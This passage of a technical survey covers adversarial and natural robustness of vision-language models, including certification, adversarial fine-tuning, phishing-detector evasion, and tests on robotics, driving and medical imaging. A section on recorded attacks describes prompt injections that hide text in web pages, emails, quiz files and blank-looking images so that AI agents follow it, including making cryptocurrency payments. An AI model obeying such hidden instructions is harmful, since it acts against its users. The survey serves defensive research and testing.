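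These radii are large mainly because of the decision rule. The smoothed filter flags an input if more than about one in 22,000 of its noisy copies looks unsafe, whereas a majority vote would require more than half. With σ = 1, if half of an input's noisy copies look unsafe, its radius is 3.9 under this rule and zero under a majority vote. But the filter would also block a harmless input if one in 10,000 of its noisy copies looked unsafe.

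Certifying a whole vision-language model, from the encoder to the finished answer, is still an open problem. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes current certificates as best suited to individual perception components. Xia and colleagues certify only the encoder and use attacks to test the models built on it.

### Certifying a change described in words

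A certified radius in pixels is little help in judging robustness to fog, a new background or a different colour, because these changes are far larger than any radius in the table. Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*, certify CLIP's robustness to such changes using its features instead of image pixels. A user describes the change with two prompts that differ only in the attribute being changed, such as "a photo of a bus in sunshine" and "a photo of a bus in fog".

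CLIP turns each prompt into a point at distance 1 from the origin, and the two points define a plane. Yang and colleagues split the image's features into a part in that plane, of length *r*, and a remainder *z*<sub>⊥</sub> at right angles to it. They then rotate the first part towards the second prompt and leave the remainder unchanged:

$$\gamma(\varphi) = r\,(\cos\varphi\; e_1 + \sin\varphi\; e_2) + z_\perp .$$

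The vectors *e*₁ and *e*₂ are perpendicular directions in the plane, and the angle φ represents how foggy the scene is. CLIP still picks the category with the most similar text. Along this path, one category's lead over another in similarity always has the form *A* cos φ + *B* sin φ + *C*. Solving for the angles where the lead is zero gives every point at which the answer can change, exactly and without sampling.

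Suppose "bus" leads "tram" by 0.02 cos φ − 0.03 sin φ + 0.01, and the path runs from 0 to 60 degrees. The lead reaches zero at about 50 degrees. If these are the only two categories, the certified interval for "bus" is therefore 0 to about 50 degrees, or roughly the first 83% of the path. In an example from the paper, CLIP identifies a photograph of gyoza, a Japanese dumpling. The answer stays "gyoza" for the first 77% of the path towards "triangular gyoza" and then becomes "samosa". It stays "gyoza" along the whole path to "gyoza on a plate".

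### The misalignment budget

The features of a real foggy photograph will not lie exactly on the path, so Yang and colleagues allow them to be up to a distance δ away, which they call the misalignment budget. They certify an answer *c* at an angle only if its lead over every other category *c*′ exceeds δ‖*u*<sub>c</sub> − *u*<sub>c′</sub>‖₂, where *u*<sub>c</sub> and *u*<sub>c′</sub> are the features of the two category texts. In the bus example, if those features are 0.5 apart and δ is 0.01, the lead must exceed 0.005, and the certified interval shrinks from 50 degrees to about 42.

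Yang and colleagues tested a range of budgets δ on ImageNet photographs, with changes of colour, style, texture and background. At each angle, they sampled features within δ of the path and checked whether the answer changed. As δ grew, the certified share of the path shrank. Nearly all sampled features within the certified share kept the predicted answer, as did most of those outside it. They infer that the bound is conservative but reliable.

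The agreement inside the certified share only checks the calculation, since the theorem already rules out any change of answer there. The result outside it is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason that random noise is weak evidence about attacks. The features have 512 dimensions, so if the samples point in random directions, a change of length δ typically moves only about δ/23 towards any one boundary. A change straight towards the boundary could alter the answer much more often.

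Yang and colleagues chose the budgets and did not measure how far real photographs lie from the path. They formally define δ as the largest distance between the features of an image and those of a text that matches it. Lin and colleagues found that CLIP's similarity between web images and their captions averaged 0.336, which corresponds to a distance of about 1.15. When δ is 1 or more, the method can certify nothing, because no lead can exceed ‖*u*<sub>c</sub> − *u*<sub>c′</sub>‖₂. The distance that matters in practice may be much smaller, since the path starts at the image's own features and not at a text.

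### When the direction does not match the change

The guarantee carries over to photographs only if the direction from one prompt to the other matches what the real change does to the features. Real fog hides distant objects and lowers contrast, which may alter the remainder that the formula holds fixed. The word "fog" may also shift the features towards coasts or mountains, where people often photograph it. The certificate would then be valid for the path between the prompts but not for photographs of real fog.

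Yang and colleagues used series of gradually changing images to test how well the text-based path matches a path fitted to the images. For each series, they compared the share of each path over which the answer stayed the same. The two shares differed by 6.9 percentage points on average for generated pictures of pets that change colour, by 3.0 points for real photographs of cars with different backgrounds, and by 26.8 points for aircraft seen from different angles. CLIP's own similarity scores helped to order the real photographs, which makes agreement more likely, and some series showed no difference only because the answer never changed.

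A certificate is useful for photographs that nobody has taken yet. If a tester already has a foggy photograph of the bus, running the model on it is as easy as measuring how far its features are from the path. To cover photographs not yet taken, the tester would need a value of δ that holds for new images of the same change.

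## Whether protection against one kind of change helps with the other

Existing certificates cover changes far smaller than 8/255, so developers who want a model to withstand larger changes train it on perturbed images. Most start from CLIP's image encoder, which produces a robust CLIP. Several studies have also tested robust CLIPs on plausible changes, and some found that they did worse than the original CLIP.

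### Adversarial fine-tuning

Adversarial fine-tuning takes a finished encoder *g* and adjusts its weights θ so that it does well even on the worst perturbation a search can find for each training picture *x*<sub>i</sub>:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big).$$

The training program alternates between the two parts. For the bus photograph, it first holds the weights fixed and searches for a harmful δ, typically in about ten steps. Each step moves every pixel value in the direction that raises the loss *L*, then cuts any change larger than ε back to ε. The program then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered photograph. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) needed only two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train the original CLIP.

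The two best-known methods differ in their loss. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses class labels. If *s*<sub>k</sub> is the similarity between the perturbed picture and the text for class *k*, and *y* is the correct class, its loss is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = -\log \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

FARE, the method of Schlarmann and colleagues, uses no labels. It keeps the features of the perturbed picture close to those that the original encoder *g*<sub>0</sub> gives the clean one:

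$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \big\|g_\theta(x+\delta) - g_0(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

TeCoA protects only the distinctions between ImageNet's 1,000 class names. Its similarity measure also ignores the length of the feature vector, which models such as LLaVA use. FARE is designed to preserve the features of clean pictures, so developers can put the new encoder into an existing model without retraining the rest.

### Gains and costs since 2024

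Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods on 13 image datasets that neither had used in training. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with the training budget in brackets.

| Encoder | Clean pictures | Attacked at 2/255 | Attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
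| FARE (4/255) | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

In LLaVA, the stronger FARE encoder raised VQA v2 accuracy under attack at 4/255 from zero to 30.5%, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 74.5% to 68.3%. At the same budget, it also stopped every attempt to make LLaVA produce a chosen sentence. The protection weakens when changes exceed the budget used in training. At 16/255, the budget of most tests on commercial models, 65% of the attacks in *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) succeeded against the same encoder.

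Later methods try to lose less accuracy on clean pictures. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, used a vision-language model to describe each training picture in about 50 words. Their method, QT-AFT, adds to FARE's loss a second term that keeps each perturbed picture close to its description. On a mid-sized CLIP, average accuracy at 4/255 rose from FARE's 22.4% to 25.8%, and clean accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.6%. Removing adjectives and adverbs from the descriptions lowered robust accuracy by 1.5 points. Removing nouns lowered it on most datasets but raised it from 14.6% to 20.8% on a texture dataset whose labels are adjectives.

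On a larger CLIP model, QT-AFT scored 24.7% for robustness against FARE's 25.5%, but without the PCAM dataset, QT-AFT leads by 24.3% to 23.5%. PCAM tests whether a model can tell if a tissue sample contains a tumour. FARE scored exactly 48.0% on it both with and without an attack, as a model would if it gave every picture the same answer.

The advantage of descriptions was smaller when another group ran the comparison. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, trained and tested a small CLIP at 2/255 on 16 datasets. QT-AFT scored 29.9% under attack, compared with 29.3% for FARE, but was a point lower on clean pictures. Their own method, TRAG, measures how CLIP's text features respond to small changes in the text input, and penalises image features most for drifting in the same directions. It scored 35.1%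 under attack and 59.6% on clean pictures, where the original CLIP scored 65.6%. Its lead over FARE on clean pictures shrinks from 2.5 points to 1.7 without ImageNet, on which all the methods had trained.

### An audit with naturally difficult images

*Beyond Standard Benchmarks* examines whether these encoders also cope with unperturbed pictures. It covers 22 models: three CLIP models from OpenAI and one built on a ResNet, six robust CLIPs (four FARE and two TeCoA), four SigLIP2 encoders from Google, four PaliGemma 2 models that join a SigLIP encoder to a language model, and four BLIP-2 models. The three tasks are classifying pictures, marking the pixels of a described object, and answering questions.

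The difficult images come from three main sources. RTA-100 has 1,000 photographs of objects with a misleading label attached. ImageNet-A has 7,500 photographs that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, although people recognise about 90% of them. The third set contains pictures generated by a classifier-guided search, which began with 20 descriptions for each of ten animals and recombined the most misleading ones over eight generations. A score on this set therefore depends partly on which classifier was used.

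The audit concludes that Robust CLIP was less robust than standard CLIP, and that fine-tuning against small perturbations may amplify other weaknesses. Robust CLIP classified 34.17% of ImageNet-A and 31.6% of RTA-100 correctly. SigLIP2 did best overall in all three tasks. BLIP-2 was less sensitive to misleading writing but segmented poorly, and its versions with a FLAN-T5 language model were more robust than those with OPT.

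The classification results are the most reliable. GPT-4o wrote the questions and answers about ImageNet-A and the generated animals, and an automatic tool drew the object outlines, so some reference answers may be wrong. The question-answering systems also differ in more than their encoders, since the CLIP models use a small added network while SigLIP2 uses a full language model.

### Checking the comparison with CLIP

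The audit's text gives a score for standard CLIP only on the generated animals, 38.25%. It doesn't give the models' sizes or input resolutions, and ImageNet-A scores depend heavily on both. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment*, measured 30.3% for a small CLIP with patches of 32 by 32 pixels. *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025) reports 47.8% with patches of 16 by 16. Wang and colleagues report 70.8% for the large version and 77.5% for the same version with higher-resolution input. Robust CLIP's 34.17% is above 30.3% but less than half of 77.5%, so a comparison that doesn't match size and resolution could suggest that it does either better or worse than standard CLIP.

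Wang and colleagues also compare five encoders of the same design and size. The four robust ones started from the CLIP in the first row of this table, which shows accuracy on unperturbed pictures, in percent.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet-R (artistic styles) | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.5 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
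| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.1 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 32.5 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.8 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 23.7 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 74.9 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 19.8 |

The audit's finding on ImageNet-A therefore still holds after the check. The milder FARE encoder lost only one point on ImageNet but 30 on ImageNet-A, and training at the larger budget caused larger losses. However, the milder encoder lost almost nothing on drawings and artistic renderings, so the harm does not extend to every visible change.

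Wang and colleagues suspect that the encoders overfitted to ImageNet, which is much less varied than CLIP's original training data. With TeCoA, that could happen even without perturbations, because training on 1,000 labels may make an encoder worse at everything else. With FARE, the perturbations must be involved, because the new encoder starts out identical to the original. Without perturbations, the loss would already be zero and training would change nothing. Training with the same perturbations on more varied pictures might still do less damage.

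ImageNet-A may also be unusually hard for these encoders because it was built from photographs that ImageNet-trained classifiers get wrong, and fine-tuning on ImageNet may lead an encoder to make similar errors. ObjectNet, a set of household objects in unusual positions and settings, was not filtered this way. The milder FARE encoder still lost 15.5 points on it, half as much as on ImageNet-A, so the filtering cannot explain the whole loss.

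Robust CLIP scores low on ImageNet-A partly because it has lost some of the original CLIP's ability to recognise things outside ImageNet, even when the images are not difficult. On EuroSAT, a set of ordinary satellite images, its accuracy is 25.3%, compared with 62.6% for the original.

The 31.6% on misleading labels is harder to interpret, since an encoder can fail by reading the label or by not recognising the object. Robust CLIP seems to be worse at reading text. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6% when it used the stronger FARE encoder. Testing the same photographs with the labels covered, as SCAM does, would show how many errors the labels cause.

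### Full systems under fog, blur and noise

The audit acknowledges that a frozen encoder with an added network may not behave like a complete vision-language model. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) tests complete models. It pairs LLaVA with several encoders and has it describe photographs under 15 types of corruption with each. One encoder has about a billion parameters, three times as many as CLIP's encoder, and its developers trained it on perturbed web images from the start before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. The table shows the percentage drop in caption score from the mildest to the strongest severity.

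| Corruption | CLIP | FARE (4/255) | Large robust encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower contrast | 31 | 94 | 96 |
| Fog | 14 | 84 | 57 |
| Motion blur | 22 | 61 | 40 |
| Gaussian noise | 34 | 56 | 28 |
| Glass blur | 59 | 70 | 49 |
| Elastic distortion | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| JPEG compression | 11 | 8 | 2 |

FARE made LLaVA much more sensitive to fog and low contrast, and slightly less sensitive to JPEG compression and elastic distortion. The percentages behind these comparisons exclude any performance already lost at the mildest severity. Part of FARE's disadvantage may also come from resolution, since its developers trained it on smaller images than LLaVA's usual encoder takes.

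*Robust-LLaVA* attributes FARE's losses to fine-tuning that weakened CLIP's ability to generalise. The large encoder's results partly support this, because the encoder was more stable than CLIP under noise, glass blur and compression. But it did no better than FARE when contrast was reduced, which suggests a second cause.

Whether adversarial training helps with a plausible change may depend on whether the change adds small differences to a picture or shrinks the ones that carry its content. JPEG compression makes small, scattered changes to pixel values and leaves the large differences in place, so learning to ignore small changes should help. Lowering the contrast, as fog also does, shrinks the large differences. Suppose the contrast of the bus photograph is so low that every pixel value lies within four steps of the same grey. A person with a good screen might still make out the bus, but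 an encoder that ignored every change of up to 4/255 would give the photograph the same features as a plain grey rectangle. The experiment was not designed to test this explanation, but the order of the results fits it.

Robust encoders also seem to offer little protection against irrelevant content. In tests by Liu, Chen and colleagues, a robust CLIP encoder made little difference to LLaVA.

### Training on perturbations from the start

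Wang and colleagues trained a new CLIP on perturbed pictures from the start, using more than five billion training samples from the web, instead of fine-tuning on ImageNet. Their encoder, ΔCLIP, classified 74.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly, and 60.0% when the pictures were perturbed at 4/255. The best fine-tuned encoder reached 42.5% at the same perturbation size. ΔCLIP was also more accurate than OpenAI's CLIP on artistic styles (91.3%) and sketches (68.3%).

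ΔCLIP scored 46.1% on ImageNet-A, far below the 70.8% of OpenAI's CLIP. But OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP with no adversarial training, scored 46.5%, and OpenAI's training data seem to suit ImageNet-A unusually well. ΔCLIP is also larger than both of these models. Isolating the effect of the perturbations would require comparing ΔCLIP with an encoder of the same size, trained on the same images without them.

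*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compares image encoders inside LLaVA that match in size and resolution, though not in training data. Averaged over four sets of questions about pictures, the original CLIP's accuracy was 54.6% on clean pictures and zero under a strong attack at 8/255. FARE scored 48.5% and 14.2%, and an encoder trained from the start on perturbed web pictures scored 51.9% and 25.9%. More varied training data therefore seems to add protection and avoid much of the accuracy loss on clean pictures.

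Malik and colleagues found that perturbing the pictures only when training LLaVA itself, with the original CLIP encoder, lowered clean accuracy from 54.5% to 36.5% and left accuracy under attack at zero. In *Robust-LLaVA*, using the original CLIP alongside the large robust encoder raised the caption score on clean photographs from 110 to 126 but lowered it from 93 to 18 under attack at 4/255, because an attacker needs to mislead only the weaker encoder.

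Stronger protection also changes what a successful perturbation looks like. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust versions of LLaVA at 16/255 to make them produce a chosen sentence, parts of that sentence seemed to appear as visible writing in the altered pictures. They suggest that also training on misleading writing might make the models even more robust, but they did not test this.

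### Whether plausible robustness reduces computed errors

The high-resolution CLIP that scored 77.5% on ImageNet-A scored zero on the same collection under a white-box attack with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Robustness to difficult, unaltered photographs therefore gives no protection against such an attack.

SigLIP2's success in the audit has similar limits, because the audit did not attack it with computed perturbations. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) did not use them either. It tested 36 image models on noise, coloured masks, added objects, corruptions and artistic styles, and SigLIP2 was again among the best. Across all the models, failure rates were about 3 points lower with ten times as many training pictures and about 13 points lower with ten times the model size. Larger models also tended to have more training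 data, so these figures do not separate the two effects. Careful data selection seemed to matter more than quantity, because the best model, DINOv2, had trained on less than a hundredth as many pictures as SigLIP2.

Even among visible changes, protection against one kind may not extend to another. Zimmerli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on pictures, half of them overlaid with a coloured geometric mask. The model was then robust to masks with new shapes but not new colours.

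Training on random noise should help a little against computed perturbations, because when a model makes fewer errors on noisy inputs, the nearest input it gets wrong tends to be further from the original. But in the linear example, making errors in noise ten thousand times rarer only doubled that distance.

Adding noise when the model is in use can help more, as long as the attacker has not fully adapted to it. Malik and colleagues added random noise to attacked pictures before LLaVA's ordinary CLIP encoder processed them. This raised scores on those pictures from near zero to about the level of robust encoders, and adding noise barely changed scores on clean pictures. The similarity between the features of attacked and clean pictures rose from 0.53 to 0.71, so the noise had undone part of the perturbation. The gain held when the attacker averaged over many noisy copies, but not when an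 attacker with full knowledge of the system adapted the attack to the defence.

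## Evidence from deployed systems

Adding noise protected LLaVA only against attackers who had not fully adapted to it, so the value of such a defence depends on what real attackers know and how much effort they make. Recorded incidents are the most direct evidence of both. Researchers also attack live products and simulate attacks in laboratories, but *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that when academics attack a production system, it is often unclear who would want to do so in real life.

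### What phishers changed

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords. Some detectors look for such pages by comparing a page's appearance with that of well-known brands' websites. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) studied one such commercial detector in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so human experts had to check them.

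Most of those pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 of the phishing pages to try to work out what the phishers had done to avoid detection. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the counts. The company's name had an unusual style on 25 pages, the logo was blurry on 23, and 20 used cropping. The name was missing from 16 pages and the logo from 13, while 12 used a different logo and 11 stretched the logo. The counts for all 11 tactics add up to 147, which means many pages used more than one. Phishers have used these tricks for decades, and none requires access to a model's parameters.

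The counts are inferences, since only the phishers know why they made a page look the way it does. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. The sample also leaves out the detector's worst mistakes. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a commercial detector of this type, which blocks pages that score high for similarity to a brand, lets through pages that score low, and sends those in between to human analysts. A page that fooled the detector completely would score low and never reach the analysts, so the sample would miss any very effective perturbation that a phisher had computed.

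Other parts of the company's system still identified the phishing pages that got past the visual detector, according to PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, which copies an entry from a public database of attacks on AI systems.

Omitting the logo from a phishing page also works against PhishVLM, a newer detector that uses a vision-language model. *TraceScope* (2026) reports that logo-based detectors, including PhishVLM, caught only about 0% to 12% of phishing pages without logos. TraceScope's own system, which also examines how a page behaves, caught 56%. The problem seems to be the reliance on logos more than the use of a vision-language model. In *From ML to LLM*, a detector built on such a model caught altered pages more reliably than three older detectors, though it still missed some.

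### The search for computed attacks

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradient calculations. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about attacks on computer networks, but it relies on their work rather than a new search.

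Real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. A company that finds a misclassified image in its logs sees an ordinary picture and a wrong answer, as it would with any other error. To identify the cause, it would need the original image or a test that reliably detects computed perturbations. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore weaker evidence about imperceptible changes than about visible ones.

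They also argue, on economic grounds, that attackers choose the cheapest method that works. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector while querying it as few times as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often treat a low query count as a sign of a cheap attack, but such an attack can still take a lot of human work.

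Computing a perturbation now takes only minutes on a consumer graphics card. But Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, who had already argued that the main expense is building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious signature, rather than the optimisation. This economic argument is a good explanation of why phishers did not need gradient-based attacks in 2022, but we can't use it to predict what they would do if blurry logos stopped working.

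### Recorded attacks on AI assistants

Few recorded attacks from 2025 and 2026 involve vision-language models, and there seems to be no public record of one that used computed pixel changes. The recorded attacks on AI assistants used hidden text instead. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) describes phishing emails, found by the company Barracuda, that aimed to manipulate both the reader and the reader's AI assistant.

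These attackers do want something to go unnoticed, but they hide it by giving the person and the model different inputs. Howard (2026) demonstrated this in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, using an algebra quiz and two live assistants, Claude and Codex. The printed page had five questions and an optional challenge. One version of the file also contained a problem in its text that was invisible on the page, and both assistants solved it. A test with small pixel changes would not detect this weakness, because the assistants did not misread any picture.

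Antipov reported in *Пустая на вид картинка — полноценная команда для ИИ* (2026) that the company DeepKeep showed that an image which looks blank to people can carry an instruction for a model. Automatic resizing can also give a model content that its user does not see. *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* describes pages that completely bypassed the image classifier in Google Chrome's phishing detector while remaining visually useful. These demonstrations show that weaknesses exist, but they don't measure how often criminals exploit them.

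### Who needs a change to go unnoticed

A phisher needs the victim to trust the page, but can achieve that without hiding every change. Yuan and colleagues showed ordinary phishing pages to half of 470 participants and pages that had evaded a detector to the other half. Participants recognised 51% of the ordinary phishing pages and 63% of the real evasive ones. The evasive pages imitated fewer brands and came from a different collection, so the changes may not explain the gap.

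Pages that Yuan and colleagues altered themselves give a cleaner comparison. Participants recognised 85% of pages with added typing errors as phishing, but only 50% to 56% of pages with a new background image, extra pictures at the bottom or a visible password, about the same as for unaltered phishing pages. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 of the participants' explanations for pages with a new background, and only three mentioned the background. A large, visible change therefore need not make people suspicious. These participants knew that the study was about phishing, so people browsing normally would probably catch fewer pages. Draganovic and colleagues did not tell their 126 participants that the study was about phishing, and some well-made evasive pages deceived nearly all of them.

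Some phishers seem to use subtle changes. Push Security's *Visual obfuscation*, an entry in the company's catalogue of phishing techniques, lists slight colour shifts that people do not notice but that disrupt an automated comparison. Making these shifts requires no gradient either. They help the phisher because the page still looks like the real one, but the phisher could also choose a visible change that the victim would accept.

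Artists who alter their pictures before posting them have good reason to keep the changes faint, because viewers will see the altered version. *Glaze* (2023) presents a tool that adds small perturbations to protect the pictures from people who download them to train an image generator to copy the artist's style. A generator trained on the altered pictures learns a wrong version of the style, so its output looks recognisably different from the artist's work.

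Glaze comes close to the case that Gilmer and colleagues could not find in 2018, in which someone starts with a particular image and needs to change it undetectably. With Glaze, however, artists perturb their own work to defend it, and they don't need to hide the change from the copyist, who may know that the pictures are protected. The change only has to be faint enough that the artist and the audience don't mind it. Tools that protect photographs of faces from similar copying have the same requirement.

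Glaze needs a different test from the ones on vision-language models because it has to influence what a generator learns during training, while the tests on commercial models try to change a finished model's answer. An artist also can't alter a picture that someone has already downloaded, but the copyist can keep trying new ways to remove the perturbation, so a fair test has to let the copyist adapt.

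Web-browsing agents are a less certain case. Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a kettle. A seller who wants the agent to choose theirs controls the product photograph, but the buyer may see the same page. An instruction written across the photograph could alarm the buyer or the marketplace's moderators, so a computed perturbation that they wouldn't notice would have some value. But the seller can also take a new photograph, put a misleading label on the kettle or lie in the description. Hiding the change matters even less if the buyer isn't watching.

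We cannot infer how often the seller would succeed from the high success rates against commercial models, because those models received the altered image on its own. An agent may see the photograph resized by the browser and as a small part of a screenshot, and it also reads the price and description. Testing the whole agent on pages with altered photographs would show how much of the effect remains.

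### Robots in cluttered and badly lit rooms

A robot can misread a scene even when nobody intends harm. *RoboStressBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contains about 7,200 examples of what it calls physical visual stress, meaning a physically plausible condition that makes the relevant detail harder to see without changing what the scene contains. It groups these conditions under material (such as a transparent cup), viewpoint (a camera looking straight down), lighting (glare) and geometry (a tool half hidden behind another object). The examples come from existing datasets, new photographs and edited pictures. The tasks are answering multiple-choice questions and marking where something is.

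For part of the benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared accuracy on the same questions before and after editing each picture to add a stress. The table gives averages for five families of open models.

| Model family | Original picture | Stressed picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 51.0% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 53.5% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3.6 | 64.3% | 40.1% |
| InternVL3.5 | 10.0% | 9.9% |
| Molmo2 | 12.2% | 11.5% |

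The Qwen models lost between 30% and 38% of their original accuracy, and the best-performing family lost the most. InternVL3.5 and Molmo2 barely changed, but their original accuracy was too low to fall much. Side effects of the editing may explain some of the loss, although annotators checked the questions against the edited pictures.

On the full benchmark, the best of 16 models scored 58.1%, GPT-5.5 scored 46.2% and Gemini 3.1 scored 44.8%. The benchmark is hard, but these scores don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from the stress, because most of the pictures have no unstressed version. For example, no model scored above 28.3% on scenes with stacked objects, but marking one object in a pile may be difficult even in perfect light. Wu and colleagues also limited every answer to 64 tokens. If that limit included hidden reasoning, it could have lowered the commercial models' scores.

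They then built a system that identifies the type of stress in a picture, has an image editor correct it, and gives the model both the original and the edited version. This raised the accuracy of a small Qwen3-VL model from 43.2% to 49.0%. The gain is modest, and an editor that brightens a dark corner may also invent details there.

### Glare on the road

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, tested five models with up to about ten billion parameters on four sets of driving questions. They added glare, fog, motion blur or the effect of a smeared lens to every picture. This table shows how glare affected accuracy on two of the sets. NuScenes-QA-mini asks about objects around the car, such as their number and location. DrivingVQA uses questions from French driving theory tests.

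| Model | NuScenes-QA-mini, clean | With glare | DrivingVQA, clean | With glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.1% | 29.5% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 38.0% | 29.8% | 55.2% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 44.5% | 37.2% | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 50.0% | 45.1% | 45.5% | 45.0% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 35.3% | 36.4% | 50.4% | 50.9% |

The same glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by more than 12 points on one dataset but did not lower it on the other. On DrivingVQA, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.2 points. The models may not be using the pictures much there, because the theory questions depend partly on knowledge of traffic rules and have only two to four options. A developer who tested only on DrivingVQA might therefore wrongly conclude that the models cope well with bad visibility.

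The glare can also hide the object needed to answer the question. With the middle values of the published settings, it turns a disc about 300 pixels across completely white, and people could not answer a question about an object inside that disc from the picture either. A model's confidence should at least fall in such cases, but Qwen3.5-9B's did not. On NuScenes-QA-mini, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 points on clean pictures to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 92% on clean pictures and 93% with glare.

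### Medical scans too poor to read

Medical images often contain artefacts, which are distortions caused by a patient's movement, the equipment or the way a technician took the image. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) tested five models on brain MRI scans, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They used 200 images of each type, half from healthy people. They added noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping or rotation, either weakly enough to leave an image readable or strongly enough to make a reliable diagnosis impossible.

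| Image type | Accuracy, original images | Relative change with weak artefacts | Strong artefacts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 64.5% | −3.3% | 19.4% |
| Retinal scan | 60.2% | −9.1% | 12.8% |
| Chest X-ray | 60.4% | −10.5% | 11.5% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the fall in chest X-ray accuracy to about 54% removed more than half of the models' advantage over guessing. Individual results varied much more. Weak noise lowered the X-ray accuracy of BiomedCLIP, a model trained on medical images, from 76.0% to 46.6%, while slight cropping made one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet better at finding brain tumours.

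The low flagging rates in the last column may be more dangerous than the lost accuracy. If 50 of every 1,000 X-rays were unreadable, models that flag 11.5% of them would give a diagnosis for about 44. The wording of the request strongly affected how often models flagged a problem. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 62.9% of the MRI scans with one strong artefact when it could answer freely, but 5.1% when it had to fill in a fixed format. Hospital software that accepts only "normal" or "diseased" may therefore suppress the warning. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and the newest models may do better.

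### Choosing a threat model for each setting

The table sets out who controls the image in each setting and what follows for testing.

| Setting | Who controls the image | Who else sees it | Cost of an error | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing detector | The phisher | The intended victim | A stolen password, or a blocked honest site | Worst case over pages that a victim would trust |
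| Protected artwork | The artist, then the copyist | The artist's audience | A generator copies the style | Faint perturbations, with a copyist who adapts |
| Web agent | The site's owner or an advertiser | The user, if watching | A bad purchase, a payment to a thief or leaked data | Worst case over text and images that would not cause alarm |
| Household robot | Usually nobody on purpose | People in the room | A broken object or an injury | Lighting, clutter and viewpoint, as often as they occur |
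| Car | Mostly weather and light, sometimes a vandal | The driver | A collision | Accuracy in each common condition, plus misleading signs |
| Medical scan | The patient, technician and scanner | A doctor, in most cases | A missed disease or needless treatment | Common artefacts, and how often the model rejects unreadable images |

The change has to be faint only in the artwork setting. Tests for the phishing and web-agent settings should include small changes, but a limit of 8/255 would exclude most of what an attacker can do. Web-agent tests should also include resized screenshots, because resampling reduced performance in VLM-RobustBench.

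System cards, the safety reports that developers release with new models, would be a good place to publish such results. A customer could use a figure for image robustness only if the card stated which changes the test covered, how many attempts the attacker had, and whether the test included the filters around the model. The phishing case shows why the last point matters, since the visual detector failed on pages that the complete system caught.

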